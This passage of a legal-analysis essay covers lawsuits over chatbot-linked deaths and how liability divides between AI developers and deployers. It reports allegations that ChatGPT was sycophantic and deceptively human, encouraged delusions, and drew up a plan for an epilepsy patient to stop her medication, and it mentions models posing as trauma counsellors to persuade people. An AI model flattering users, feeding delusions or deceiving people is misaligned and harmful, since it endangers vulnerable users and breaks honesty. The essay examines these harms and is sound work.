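According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the case settled before the court reached the merits, so no court will now decide whether the app's design contributed to Sewell's death. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment, so that question remains open.

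Another case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is ongoing. Adam Raine was 16 when he took his own life in April 2025, and his parents, Matthew and Maria, brought the suit later that year. In CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*, Adam's father described ChatGPT as agreeable, sycophantic and deceptively human. He said Adam's chats mentioned suicide roughly 250 to 270 times over seven months, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,300 times. OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributed the harm, in whole or in part, to Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT.

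Calling the harm "unforeseeable" is an argument about the knowledge test. Presumably nobody at OpenAI read those conversations as they happened, so the dispute will probably depend on what the company could have detected. OpenAI told CBS News that its safeguards are designed to identify distress, so it is harder to argue that nobody could have anticipated a distressed user. That statement doesn't settle whether better safeguards were feasible at the time or would have saved him.

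The flattery update can't have contributed to Adam's death, because he died on 11 April 2025, nearly two weeks before OpenAI began to release it. The family's complaint about flattery must concern ChatGPT as it was before the update.

The Raines' case is one of 12 against OpenAI that a San Francisco court has coordinated. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the first eight, five of which involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The plaintiffs allege a "sycophantic design" and a launch without adequate safety testing, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI has described ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service". In May 2026, National Law Review considered it unsettled whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and expected the question to reach the appeal courts.

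A newer lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the company's own rules. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a plan for her to come off her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that OpenAI's Model Spec treats the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a rule that users can't override, but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority. Her parents argue that OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit and chose not to set one here. If a court accepts this, the published ranking of rules would be evidence that the company made that choice. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI has pointed out that it has since withdrawn the model she used.

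Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design put children and other vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). They can take encouragement from a social media case. In June 2026, a California judge upheld a jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user through the design of their platforms (Mondaq, *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, 2026). Meta expects to win on appeal, however, and a court can separate design from content more easily on social media, where users write most of the content, than it could with a chatbot.

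Cause has to be shown separately for each harm, even when the defendant and the conversations are the same. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT, and the two estates are suing OpenAI in different courts. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed both suits to continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused the son's.

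### Does blaming one party excuse the other?

Critics of the focus on deployers fear that it lets developers escape responsibility. A developer can sell a persuasive or flattering model to thousands of businesses, write a usage policy, and blame the customer whenever something goes wrong. A local newspaper that uses the model can't retrain it, and probably can't afford a trial of how it shifts readers' opinions. If courts and journalists hold only the newspaper responsible, the model keeps the same tendency, which then affects the next product built on it.

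This is a good reason to look further up the chain, but not to stop looking at the deployer, because one party's responsibility doesn't necessarily reduce another's. In *Garcia*, the claims against Google went ahead alongside those against Character Technologies. They depended on what Google had allegedly contributed and known, and blaming the app's maker did not weaken them.

Blaming model makers, on the other hand, may excuse deployers. In the Zurich experiment, other companies had built the models, but none of them had asked for a model to pose as a trauma counsellor. If makers were held responsible for every such use, the researchers could claim that a safe model would have stopped them, and makers would have to monitor all their customers closely or train their models to refuse even useful persuasion.

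A person who sets out to deceive people can't excuse it by saying that nobody prevented it. The maker need not answer for everything either, but it can reasonably be held responsible for habits that its own training produced, misuse that it noticed or could easily have spotted, and products that it helped to build.

Attribution is difficult when neither organisation meant any harm. For example, a developer's model may lean slightly towards one political party, and a newspaper may add a search tool that strengthens the lean, without either knowing what the other has done. Responsibility then depends largely on who held information that the other needed. If the developer has measured the lean and tells its customers, they have a fair chance to correct it and are answerable if they do nothing. If it keeps the result to itself, the customers can still be blamed for not testing their own product,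 but the developer's failure is more serious.
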